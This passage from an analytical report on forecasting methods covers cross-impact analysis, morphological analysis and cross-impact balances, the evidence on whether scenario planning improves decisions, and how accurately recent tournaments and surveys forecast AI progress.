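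A simulation still produces a single figure because its rule for combining effects fills in the missing information with an assumption. Multiplying odds treats each event as a separate influence. Suppose B has a probability of 30%, and two events that always occur together, like a recession and a fall in output, each triple its odds. If they occur, the probability of B should rise to 56%, but the program multiplies the odds by nine and raises it to 79%.

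The main alternatives to Gordon's simulation deal with the missing numbers in different ways.

Turoff gave up the requirement that the results obey the ordinary rules of probability. In Turoff's version, the logarithm of an event's odds is a sum:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = G + C₁P₁ + C₂P₂ + …

Each *C* is the influence of another event, calculated from the experts' answers, and each *P* on the right is that event's current probability. *G* stands for everything outside the model. Turoff and Bañuls, in *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, defend this as a scale for subjective judgements about causes, which need not follow the rules of probability. In the two-event example, the formula gives B a probability of 56.25% if A happens and 12.5% if it doesn't. The average is 34%, not the 30% the experts stated, so some double counting remains. To produce a scenario, the program finds the event whose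 probability is closest to 0 or 1, treats it as settled, recalculates the rest and repeats until every event is settled. Schindler saw little reason to treat the resulting scenario as the only useful one.

Adding up influences can also produce extreme confidence. Turoff and Bañuls illustrate the method with a model of software projects that has 18 events and about 196 estimates, all by Turoff. The initial chance that users will consider the new system a success is 40%. Turoff and Bañuls then assume an organisation that is not in a technology business, prefers off-the-shelf software, has no separate evaluation unit and doesn't expect its managers to be computer literate. After the first step of the simulation, the chance of success falls to 0.5%. Many organisations fit that description, and surely more than one in 200 of them has installed software that its users liked.

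They also calculate that events outside the model account for only 9% of all influence. That figure comes from *G*, which is set to whatever value makes the formula reproduce the initial probabilities. Nobody estimated the effect of the missing events, so the 9% is not evidence that the list of events is nearly complete.

SMIC, which Duperrin and Godet introduced in 1974, follows the rules of probability. Experts estimate how likely each event is, and how likely it is if each other event does or doesn't happen. A program then assigns a probability to every combination of events, keeping these probabilities consistent with each other and as close as possible to the experts' estimates. This removes contradictions, but Mitchell and Tydeman objected that a very large number of solutions can fit equally well. The three-event example shows why. The ranking of scenarios by likelihood may therefore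 depend on which solution the program finds.

Rakesh Sarin's sequential method prevents contradictions between an expert's answers instead of repairing them afterwards. A computer checks each answer as it comes in and shows the expert what range is still possible for the next one. The expert can at least see the constraint, but seeing a range such as 0 to 60% may also influence the answer.

KSIM, which Julius Kane published in 1972, deals with trends instead of events. It expresses each variable, such as car use, as a share of its maximum and calculates how the variables raise or lower each other over time. Changes shrink as a variable approaches zero or its maximum. The output is a set of curves, so it gives no probabilities to score. Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, doubts that KSIM belongs to the cross-impact family.

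A Bayesian network is probably the cleanest fix. The analysts draw an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects, and the experts give a probability for each event under every combination of its direct causes. If none of ten events has more than two direct causes, at most 35 probabilities are enough to determine all 1,023. They can't contradict each other, and the program calculates the overall probability of B from the conditional ones, so nothing is counted twice. But the method makes the strong assumption that events with no arrow between them are related only through other arrows in the network. An ordinary network also can't contain loops, so if poor returns lead to computer research, which then improves returns, the analysts would have to treat these as separate events in successive periods.

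Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, point out that risk assessment usually aims for a conservative estimate, which may be higher than the actual risk but not lower. They consider versions of cross-impact analysis without probabilities (such as cross-impact balances) problematic for this purpose and build their own approach on probabilistic dependencies. In the three-event example, a conservative analyst would report 25%, the highest figure that the experts' judgements allow. This is twice the 12.5% that independence would give, and the gap is wide because the experts were asked for so few judgements.

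### Comparisons with what happened

The original computer study included a historical case, the decision to deploy the Minuteman missile. Gordon and Hayward made all the estimates themselves and already knew the outcome, so a plausible result would not show that the method could forecast.

Practitioners have since had many opportunities to test the adjusted probabilities against real outcomes. The research company Battelle developed cross-impact software called BASICS, and Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, reports that its later versions were used in well over 100 projects for companies and governments. Each project covered up to 24 factors with two to four possible states by a target year. Experts gave every state an initial probability, and the software adjusted it. With even ten factors per project, someone could check in about a thousand cases whether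 the initial or the adjusted probability was closer to the outcome. Millett, who managed the last rewrite of the software and ran at least 100 of the projects, reports no such check.

Millett defends the probabilities on other grounds. Many scenario planners, following Pierre Wack of Shell, reject them because they make a scenario look like a forecast and suggest more precision than anyone has. They advise managers to treat all scenarios as equally likely. In Millett's experience, managers instead come to favour the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to reflect wishful thinking and the company's culture, and probabilities make them consider likely futures they dislike. He says that having to state a number also brings out assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. This is believable, but it supports asking for probabilities in general, since a list of initial probabilities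 would have the same effect without a cross-impact matrix.

Schindler's thesis is a good example of how researchers evaluated the method in the 1970s. It compares four versions on fourteen criteria, including the number of estimates, the complexity of the calculations and whether the assumptions are reasonable, but it doesn't include accuracy. Schindler demonstrates the chosen version on a hypothetical crisis in South Asia, so the results can't be checked against real events.

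The clearest attempt to check predictions against outcomes came much later, in *Validating Cross-Impact Analysis in Project Risk Management* (Bañuls, López-Vargas and colleagues, 2016), which used Turoff's formula to model consulting projects at an engineering company. Two of the company's executives chose 13 events. Four concerned the start of a project, such as whether the team had the right skills and whether someone influential at the client supported it. Five concerned its course, and four its results: delivery on time, a satisfied customer, the planned profit and a benefit to the company's image. The executives based the initial probabilities on company records and long experience.

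The researchers then compared the model with projects that the company carried out in the following year. With only the four starting conditions entered, the model was wrong on 6.35% of its predictions about the other nine events. When they also entered what had happened during the project, it was wrong on 3.57% of its predictions about the four results. (The paper gives the number of projects as 22, but its percentages fit 21. That would mean 12 errors in 189 predictions and 3 in 84.)

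These figures look impressive at first. The paper doesn't compare them with a simpler method, but its initial probabilities allow a rough comparison. If the projects were typical for the company, the model did far better on the nine events than someone who always predicted the more common outcome, who would have been wrong about 33% of the time.

It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to cross-impact analysis, because a simple checklist gives nearly the same predictions. The paper lists the model's predictions for all 16 combinations of starting conditions. A rule that predicts a satisfied customer when at least three of the four conditions hold, and a dissatisfied one otherwise, agrees with the model in 15 of the 16. The same rule also agrees with it in 15 cases for delivery on time. The executives evidently knew that projects with a bad start tend to go badly, but they could have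 applied that knowledge without a 13-by-13 matrix. The paper does not report which combinations the real projects had, so readers cannot tell whether the matrix predicted their outcomes better than the checklist would have.

Hindsight could also have made the predictions look better, because the researchers entered the starting conditions for projects that were already finished. Whether a team "correctly identified" the client's needs is a matter of opinion, and people who know that the client ended up unhappy are more likely to say that it didn't. The model made no errors on five of the nine events, including whether the project was well managed and whether the consultants did their work properly. Perfect results on so many events in such a messy subject make hindsight a serious possibility. The paper also gives no rule for turning a probability into a yes or no, so a prediction of 57% may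 count the same as one of 95%.

Even if its results are taken at face value, the study provides little evidence about long-range forecasting, because the two executives had managed large engineering projects for more than twenty years and could look up in company records how often each problem had occurred. Experts who use cross-impact analysis on new technologies or wars have no such records. *Predicting the Impact of Multiple Risks on Project Performance*, a later article on the same approach by Bañuls, López and colleagues, again reports high explanatory capacity on a sample of projects from an engineering company.

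This is a thin record for a method that dates from 1966. One reason may be that few people outside consulting firms use it. Panula-Ontto, who has developed a version of the method, describes the techniques as little known, rarely used and poorly documented, and suspects that consultancies may have others they have never published. Clients who pay for a study of the next ten years also seldom pay to have it checked later against what happened.

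### Are conditional questions easier to answer?

Without direct tests, the case for cross-impact analysis rests on the assumption that experts judge conditional probabilities better than unconditional ones, at least sometimes. Gordon called this assumption unproved. All forecasts that break a question into conditional steps, including several models of AI risk, rely on the same assumption.

Splitting a question into parts could reduce an expert's error, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the true probability of A is 50%, and B has a 60% chance if A happens and a 20% chance if it doesn't, so B has a 40% chance overall. Suppose also that each of the expert's estimates, including a direct estimate of B, is typically off by 10 percentage points, and that the errors are unrelated to each other. If the expert instead estimates the probability of A and the two conditional probabilities of B,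 and a computer combines them, the typical error for B falls to about 8 points, because errors in the two conditional probabilities partly cancel out.

Splitting the question does reduce the error, but only through averaging, and there are easier ways to average. Averaging direct answers from three independent experts would give a typical error of about 6 points, for the same number of judgements. The gain from splitting also disappears if an expert's errors are related. An expert who overestimates the probability of B by 10 points both with A and without it will overestimate it by 10 points overall, and the computer's calculation can't remove that error.

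Splitting a forecast into conditional questions should help more when experts know more about the parts than about the whole. An engineer may have no idea whether a government will approve a new reactor, but a good idea of how long construction would take if it did. A conditional question lets the engineer estimate the construction time while someone else judges the politics. Averaging everyone's overall guesses would waste some of that knowledge. In the typical cross-impact matrix, however, the same experts fill in all 90 cells, many of which link events from fields that none of them knows well.

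Using a computer to combine people's judgements has better support. Schindler cites a review by Fischer and colleagues which found that in complex tasks, people's unaided judgements are often less accurate than formal rules. People tend to use only a few pieces of information and combine them badly. But a formal rule also gives poor results if its inputs or structure are poor, and the early cross-impact programs added errors of their own.

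A fair test would be easy and quick to run. Organisers of a forecasting tournament could pick ten related questions that resolve within a year and ask some forecasters for direct probabilities and others for a full cross-impact matrix. They could then score the initial probabilities, the adjusted ones, and a plain average of direct forecasts that took the same total time to produce. Matching the time is essential because filling in a matrix makes people think about the questions for much longer, and a second look improves forecasts by itself.

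## What do morphological analysis and cross-impact balances deliver, and is it useful?

Both methods produce a list of scenarios consistent with the experts' judgements, but neither shows how likely each scenario is. Readers can often trace a scenario's presence or absence to a particular judgement, which is hard to do when someone writes scenarios from intuition. But one doubtful judgement can remove a scenario that deserved attention, and there is little evidence that scenario methods in general lead to better decisions.

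### Judging pairs instead of combinations

In a morphological analysis, specialists list the possible values of each dimension of a problem. These values should cover every possibility without overlapping. The specialists then strike out every combination that contains two values that cannot occur together.

Judging pairs of values instead of whole combinations saves the specialists a great deal of work. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* gives the example of six dimensions with four values each, which make 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Six dimensions form 15 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so the specialists make only 240 judgements. Rejecting one pair of values removes 4⁴ = 256 combinations, because the other four dimensions can each take any of their four values.

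Specialists reject some pairs as contradictory by definition and others as impossible or highly improbable in practice. A rejection on practical grounds is a forecast, but the final table marks both kinds of rejection with the same cross.

Checking pairs also misses conflicts that arise only among three or more values. For example, a government may be able to afford any two of a larger army, a new fleet and a tax cut, but not all three. Every pair passes the check, so the impossible combination stays on the list until someone notices it.

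Johansen used the method to prepare scenarios for Norway's Defence Study 2007. The group described each threat by its actor (a state, a network, a business or individuals), goal, method and means. These dimensions had 4, 4, 8 and 6 values, which gave 768 combinations and 176 pairs of values. The group kept only 12 combinations and sorted them into six classes: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and military peacetime operations.

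One of the rejected pairs was a state taking military control of all of Norway. Johansen accepts that states in general can do this. The analysts rejected the pair because Russia was the only candidate, and they thought it lacked the forces to succeed against Norway and NATO, then or in the foreseeable future. They also removed every scenario in which the attacker wants to change the regime, a quarter of the original 768, because that would require control of the whole country.

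The analysts may well have been right about Russia's forces, but a state can attempt something it is too weak to achieve. Russia's advance on Kyiv in 2022 failed, but Ukraine still had to fight it off. Johansen recommends morphological analysis because ordinary scenario planning tends to leave out rare and extreme events, which matter most to defence planners. If specialists can reject a pair for being highly improbable, morphological analysis may leave out the same events.

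### Why the share of survivors is not a probability

Strategic attack and military peacetime operations each account for one of the 12 surviving combinations. If the combinations were equally likely, a large-scale attack on Norway would be as probable as foreign exercises and intelligence gathering, which Johansen calls "endemic".

The counts also depend on how finely the analysts divide each dimension. If they had split "individuals" into lone individuals and small groups, and judged both the same way, terrorist attack would have accounted for 4 of 14 survivors instead of 3 of 12.

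For similar reasons, the reduction from 768 combinations to 12 is a poor measure of how much the group learned. The 768 included many that nobody would have proposed, such as an individual imposing economic sanctions to gather military intelligence.

### Adding up influences

Standard morphological analysis records only whether two values can coexist. *Cross-impact balances* also record how strongly one state of affairs promotes or hinders another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed the method in 2001 for a study of Europe's electricity markets and published it in 2006. It avoids probabilities partly because critics thought expert judgements were too weak a basis for the complex calculations of older cross-impact methods.

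Analysts again choose dimensions and list the possible states of each. Experts then score the effect of every state on every state of the other dimensions, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains how to check a scenario against these scores. For each state *l* of dimension *j*, add up the effects of the states that the scenario contains in the other dimensions:

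impact score of state *l* = sum over all other dimensions *i* of C(zᵢ, l)

where *zᵢ* is the scenario's state in dimension *i* and *C* is the experts' score for its effect on *l*. The scores for all the states of one dimension form its *impact balance*. A scenario is consistent if, in every dimension, the state it contains has the highest score in the balance. Ties are allowed.

Suppose regulation of a technology can be strict or lax, and its development slow or fast. Strict regulation favours slow development (+2 for slow, −2 for fast), and lax regulation favours fast development (+2 for fast, −2 for slow). Slow development weakly favours strict regulation (+1 for strict, −1 for lax). Fast development weakly favours lax regulation (+1 for lax, −1 for strict), perhaps because a booming industry has more money for lobbying.

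| Scenario | Balance for regulation (strict, lax) | Balance for development (slow, fast) | Consistent? | Consistent if fast development instead favours strict regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, slow | +1, −1 | +2, −2 | Yes | Yes |
| Strict, fast | −1, +1 | +2, −2 | No | No |
| Lax, slow | +1, −1 | −2, +2 | No | No |
| Lax, fast | −1, +1 | −2, +2 | Yes | No |

Two of the four scenarios are consistent, because strict regulation and slow development support each other, as do lax regulation and fast development. If the experts change one judgment and decide that fast development alarms the public and leads to strict regulation, only the scenario with strict regulation and slow development remains consistent. Reasonable people could disagree about that judgment, and in this example it determines whether planners see any scenario with fast development.

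If the experts also decide that slow development leads to lax regulation, because governments want to revive the industry, no scenario is consistent. Strict regulation slows development, which brings lax regulation, and lax regulation speeds development up, which brings back strict regulation. This cycle is a plausible future, but it won't appear on a list of consistent scenarios. Analysts can find it with a procedure called *succession*, in which they repeatedly move every dimension to its highest-scoring state.

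An inconsistent scenario may still be possible. Strict regulation and fast development could coexist for years if companies had already built their factories. A morphological analysis would probably keep that combination, while cross-impact balances reject it because at least one factor in it is under pressure to change.

With more dimensions, influences can conflict. In an example by Weimer-Jehle, five acquaintances can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 3⁵ = 243 scenarios. Tom thinks highly of Helen and also listens to Max. If Helen agrees and Max disagrees, her view adds 3 to the score for Tom agreeing and his subtracts 2. The total is +1, so a scenario in which Tom stays indifferent is inconsistent.

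Only two of the 243 scenarios are consistent. In one, Nancy and Max agree and everybody else disagrees. Tom and Ray are on the same side although neither directly influences the other, which a reader of the separate judgements could easily miss. In the other scenario, everyone is indifferent. It counts as consistent only because the rule allows ties. Nobody is pushing Max in any direction, so all three of Max's options score zero.

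Indirect effects of this kind are the main argument for using an algorithm. Weimer-Jehle (2023) points out in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* that ten dimensions can influence each other in 90 ways, about half of which usually matter. If each dimension has three states, there are about 59,000 combinations. Psychological experiments suggest that people can keep track of about seven things at once, perhaps fewer. A group that writes scenarios from intuition is therefore unlikely to have weighed everything its members know.

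That is a good reason to let a computer do the addition, but it doesn't show that the judgements are right or that real-world influences add up so simply. Weimer-Jehle acknowledges that the method is for studying people's mental models of reality, not reality itself.

Because single judgements matter so much, analysts can vary the scores at random and see which scenarios stay consistent. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, did this for Germany's energy transition, using judgements from a language model instead of human experts. Their analysis had 15 dimensions with three states each, which gives more than 14 million combinations. They measured a scenario's robustness as the share of runs in which it stayed consistent. A share of 90% would mean that the scenario depends little on the exact scores, not that it has a 90%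 chance of happening. If all the experts made the same large mistake, a scenario could stay consistent in every run and still be wrong.

Analysts also count how many starting points lead to each consistent scenario under succession, but this count is no better as a probability. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules for adjusting the states, such as changing all the inconsistent dimensions at once or only the most inconsistent one. All four lead to the same consistent scenarios but can give different counts, and the probability of a future shouldn't depend on which rule an analyst prefers.

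### Did the list contain what happened?

A Brier score can't be calculated without probabilities, so researchers would have to check whether the list contained what happened and how narrow it was. In the Norwegian case, 12 combinations drawn at random from the 768 would be much too easy to beat, because so many of the 768 are absurd. A better comparison for the 12 combinations the method kept would be 12 scenarios that similar officers write in an afternoon without it.

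Somebody would also have to decide in advance how to classify events. Suppose a foreign intelligence service hires criminals to sabotage a power station. Each combination allows only one type of actor, which can be a state, a network or individuals. None of the 12 surviving combinations has a state using non-military force, so the list misses this event if the actor is classified as a state but includes it if the actor is classified as a network.

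A single project also yields too few outcomes to judge a method. Ritchey's work for the Swedish defence research agency could in principle supply more. By 2009, Ritchey counted about 80 projects that had used computer-aided morphological analysis since 1995, though not all concerned the future. But the pair judgements behind the published military examples were still restricted, so outsiders could not see why a combination had been left out. Johansen published the Norwegian judgements about a decade after the original study but did not compare the 12 scenarios with what had happened since.

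Zwicky's work on jet and rocket engines looks like a more promising test case, because engineers have since built many engines. Ritchey mentions this work but doesn't compare Zwicky's combinations with later designs. Even a close match would be weak evidence that the method works for political scenarios, because an engine designer can reject a pair that physics rules out, while analysts who rule out an invasion rely on their view of another government's strength and intentions.

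Climate research has come closer to testing cross-impact balances. Schweizer's *Reflections on cross-impact balances* discusses applying the method retrospectively and prospectively to two global scenario exercises. A retrospective application can show that an older scenario contradicts what experts believe about how its parts interact. That may be a good reason to revise the scenario, but it only compares one set of opinions with another and doesn't check either against events.

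Weimer-Jehle's book also plots actual carbon dioxide emissions against the early years of 40 scenarios that the UN's climate panel published in 2000. It compares how those scenarios and a set from cross-impact balances divide among four classes of carbon intensity, using figures from a study published in 2012. By then, researchers already had about a decade of emissions data, so a good match could partly reflect hindsight unless the experts made their judgements before that decade. As in the Norwegian study, the number of scenarios in each class is not a probability.

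The judgements must be recorded before the events for a clean test. One candidate is "Iran 1395", a set of scenarios that Weimer-Jehle uses to illustrate the method. Its title refers to the Iranian year that ended in March 2017, so researchers could now compare the scenarios with what happened.

### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Most of the evidence on whether scenarios improve decisions concerns scenario planning in general. The most common approach is much simpler than morphological analysis or cross-impact balances. Planners choose the two most important uncertainties and combine two possible outcomes of each to make four scenarios.

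The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), prepared by RAND researchers, reviewed 52 publications that evaluate scenario methods. It found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that people often claim for these methods. Only one publication measured whether organisations that use scenarios perform better. In that study, which covered two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, firms that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. This may be because profitable firms have more money to spend on planning. The review found no study that had thoroughly checked, after the fact, whether scenario planning leads organisations to strategies that work well in many different futures.

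A later study has a similar weakness. Thomas Scherer describes it in *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review by the foreign-policy think tank fp21. The study rated how much foresight 70 firms needed in 2008 and how much they practised. By 2015, firms whose practice matched their need had an average profitability of 16%, compared with 10% for firms whose practice was one level above or below it. Well-managed firms are probably good at matching their planning to their needs, and they might have been just as profitable without it.

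Participants often speak well of the exercises, but effects on policy are harder to find. A year after a workshop in Mali on the future of local farming, 92% of participants agreed that it had helped them build relationships, but the researchers saw no obvious change in policy. People who had worked on scenarios for New Zealand's health sector in 1997 recalled 20 years later that everyone soon forgot the scenarios. Some of the planning from the US Coast Guard's 1998 exercise, however, helped it adapt quickly after the attacks of September 2001. fp21 treats the shortage of evidence as a reason to be cautious about the exercises, not to abandon them, because practitioners have rarely tried to evaluate their work.

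Scenarios should at least prepare people for surprises, but their record here is also poor. The European Environment Agency cites an examination of 20 scenario studies on US national security, which tended to extrapolate current concerns. In a separate comparison of 22 scenario studies, all but one of those that included surprises had relied on intuition instead of a formal procedure. This doesn't prove that formal methods suppress surprises, because planners who want surprises may prefer informal methods. But it does fit the Norwegian case, where the most extreme threat failed the consistency check. The European Environment Agency warns that claims of inconsistency can be "highly subjective".

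Experiments could separate the effect of scenarios from the effect of the kind of organisation that uses them. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) counts 23 ways of creating scenarios and says that researchers have tested few of them. In the best-known experiments, which Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, people who had worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which would be useful because most people's ranges are too narrow. Schoemaker attributed the wider ranges to the *conjunction fallacy*, the tendency to find a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. A vivid story can make an extreme outcome seem more likely, so people widen their range to include it.

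Phadnis and colleagues failed to reproduce the finding in three experiments published in 2015, and Derbyshire and colleagues failed to reproduce it in an experiment of their own. The original experiments were also weak. The participants were MBA students, Schoemaker did not assign them to groups at random, and some questions were about topics such as the medal count at the next Olympics.

Scenarios do seem to influence opinions. According to fp21, people in infrastructure workshops changed their minds about some investments depending on how useful these were in the scenario they had worked with. This makes the quality of the scenario list more important. Planners who saw only the strict, slow future from the earlier example would probably plan for slow development, even though a single disputed judgement had ruled out every other future.

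Many scholars of management and foresight distrust experiments because a laboratory removes the complexity that scenario planning is meant to handle. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that medical researchers test two treatments separately and then together, even when the combination may work better than either alone. This comparison is sound. Derbyshire and colleagues would most like to see experiments on real scenario exercises in several companies. The consistency check would be one of the easier parts to test, since organisers could let only half of the groups use it.

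### The defence planner's reply

Johansen judges scenarios by a different standard, under which Norwegian planners include a scenario because it might happen, even if they don't expect it to. They use the six classes to work out what tasks the armed forces must be able to perform, then write detailed cases to estimate how many ships, aircraft and soldiers each task needs. Many capabilities serve several tasks, so a force built for six well-chosen classes may also cope with a threat that nobody foresaw.

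This is a reasonable way to plan, but it works badly if a missing class would need different preparations. A government preparing for the occupation of the whole country might organise a resistance movement or plan for exile, neither of which it would need for a limited attack. Johansen writes that the 12 combinations contain "all possible security challenges" to Norway, but later rightly concedes that nobody can be certain the list is complete. Planners should therefore allow for missing classes.

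Johansen's stronger argument is that the method leaves a written record. The article prints the whole table of pair judgements, so a reader can find the cross that rules out an occupation of Norway, read the reason for it and disagree. Johansen also recommends changing doubtful judgements to see how this affects the list, and mentions a five-point scale as an alternative to yes or no.

Scenarios written from intuition are rarely this easy to examine, and even their writers may disagree about what they mean. In one Dutch planning project that the European Environment Agency describes, researchers found three contradictory interpretations of the axes behind the scenarios. The project continued anyway and published several documents that treated the axes differently. If its members had needed to judge 176 pairs of values together, they would probably have noticed the disagreement early.

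## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been so far?

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, especially in mathematics. RAND's 1964 panel overestimated it, expecting a machine with an IQ above 150 by 1990. The median of many people's forecasts has done well a year ahead on most benchmarks, but much worse on revenue and over longer periods. These results don't establish whose predicted date to trust for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

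### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was close to a large Delphi panel with prizes. Its 169 participants first forecast alone, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts on the threats it covered into separate online groups. The tournament had four stages, and *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* adds that the design encouraged participants to write reasons that would improve other people's forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

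By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The typical score in that sample would have been at about the third percentile among participants. But even the participants' median did not beat trend extrapolation.

On AI, both groups expected much less than happened. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes.

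| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they weren't independent, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was going to be wrong on all four. The errors are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

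The experts' forecasts about AI were less wrong than the superforecasters', but that may not be because the experts knew more. They were also more optimistic about climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A group that expected every technology to advance quickly would also have done better on AI and worse on climate technology.

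An earlier test had found similar errors. From 2021 to 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the results. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the actual score on the MATH benchmark fell in the far upper tail of their distributions. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, were the best calibrated. The superforecasters, from a firm called Hypermind, were furthest off. By the second year the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. The two tests share a benchmark and overlap in time, so their errors aren't independent.

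### One year ahead

Forecasters did better in a survey that the website AI Digest ran for 2025. Its 421 respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and were not a representative sample. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the group forecast was the median of the respondents' individual medians. The respondents were therefore a statistical group rather than a Delphi panel.

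The table gives the results as reported by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The starting scores in brackets include results from o3, a model OpenAI announced around the time the survey opened.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
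| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecast was off by 10 percentage points on average. A forecast of "no change" would have been off by 30, even when starting from the higher scores in brackets. "No change" was therefore a poor rule for AI benchmarks in 2025, although individual participants could not beat it on the mostly slow-moving questions of the 2022 tournament.

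The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These errors partly cancelled when the two groups were combined, but that depended on the proportion of people in each group, which nobody could have counted on.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Judging by the reasons respondents gave, some didn't extend the existing trend and just remarked that the test looked hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing their scores on hacking tasks because high scores would attract scrutiny.

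The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, and a better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. Epoch AI counts the first two forecasts as correct, which is fair but a little generous, because the Brier score for all three together is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.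 Forecasters had doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training in biology, but GPT-5.2 apparently did. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category, which shows that forecasting a company's ratings of its own products requires predicting its policies as well as its technology.

Over a third of respondents added a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did contain it, close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. Epoch AI suspects that people did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

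### Does short-run accuracy show whom to believe?

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show which long-run forecasts to trust. If the most accurate forecasters on questions for 2024 had also held distinctive views about extinction by 2100, that would have been a reason to prefer those views.

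In the AI Digest survey, too, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. This makes sense if people agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median AGI date was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI.

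A near-zero correlation doesn't prove that there is no relationship. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to stand out from chance. Scores based on 38 questions are also noisy. Suppose they are as unreliable as ranks in the IARPA competition, which had a correlation of 0.38 from one season to the next. A true correlation of 0.2 between skill and views on risk would then show up as about

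0.2 × √0.38 ≈ 0.12

and the tournament would probably have missed it. A strong relationship, on the other hand, would have been visible.

So the record doesn't justify dismissing people who are worried about AI as bad forecasters, or dismissing sceptics because they underestimated language models. It also gives organisers no tested way to weight forecasts for 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned before the tournament, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that feedback on such questions is slow and that good short-run proxies for them are hard to find.

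Some questions that resolve in 2030 are closer to the real disagreement. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, so it would provide little evidence for their view even if they are right.

### A panel that answers every month

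The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is surveying experts, superforecasters and the public every month for three years. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second survey in August and September 2025, including 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast whether and when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will arrive before 2100 and,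 if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

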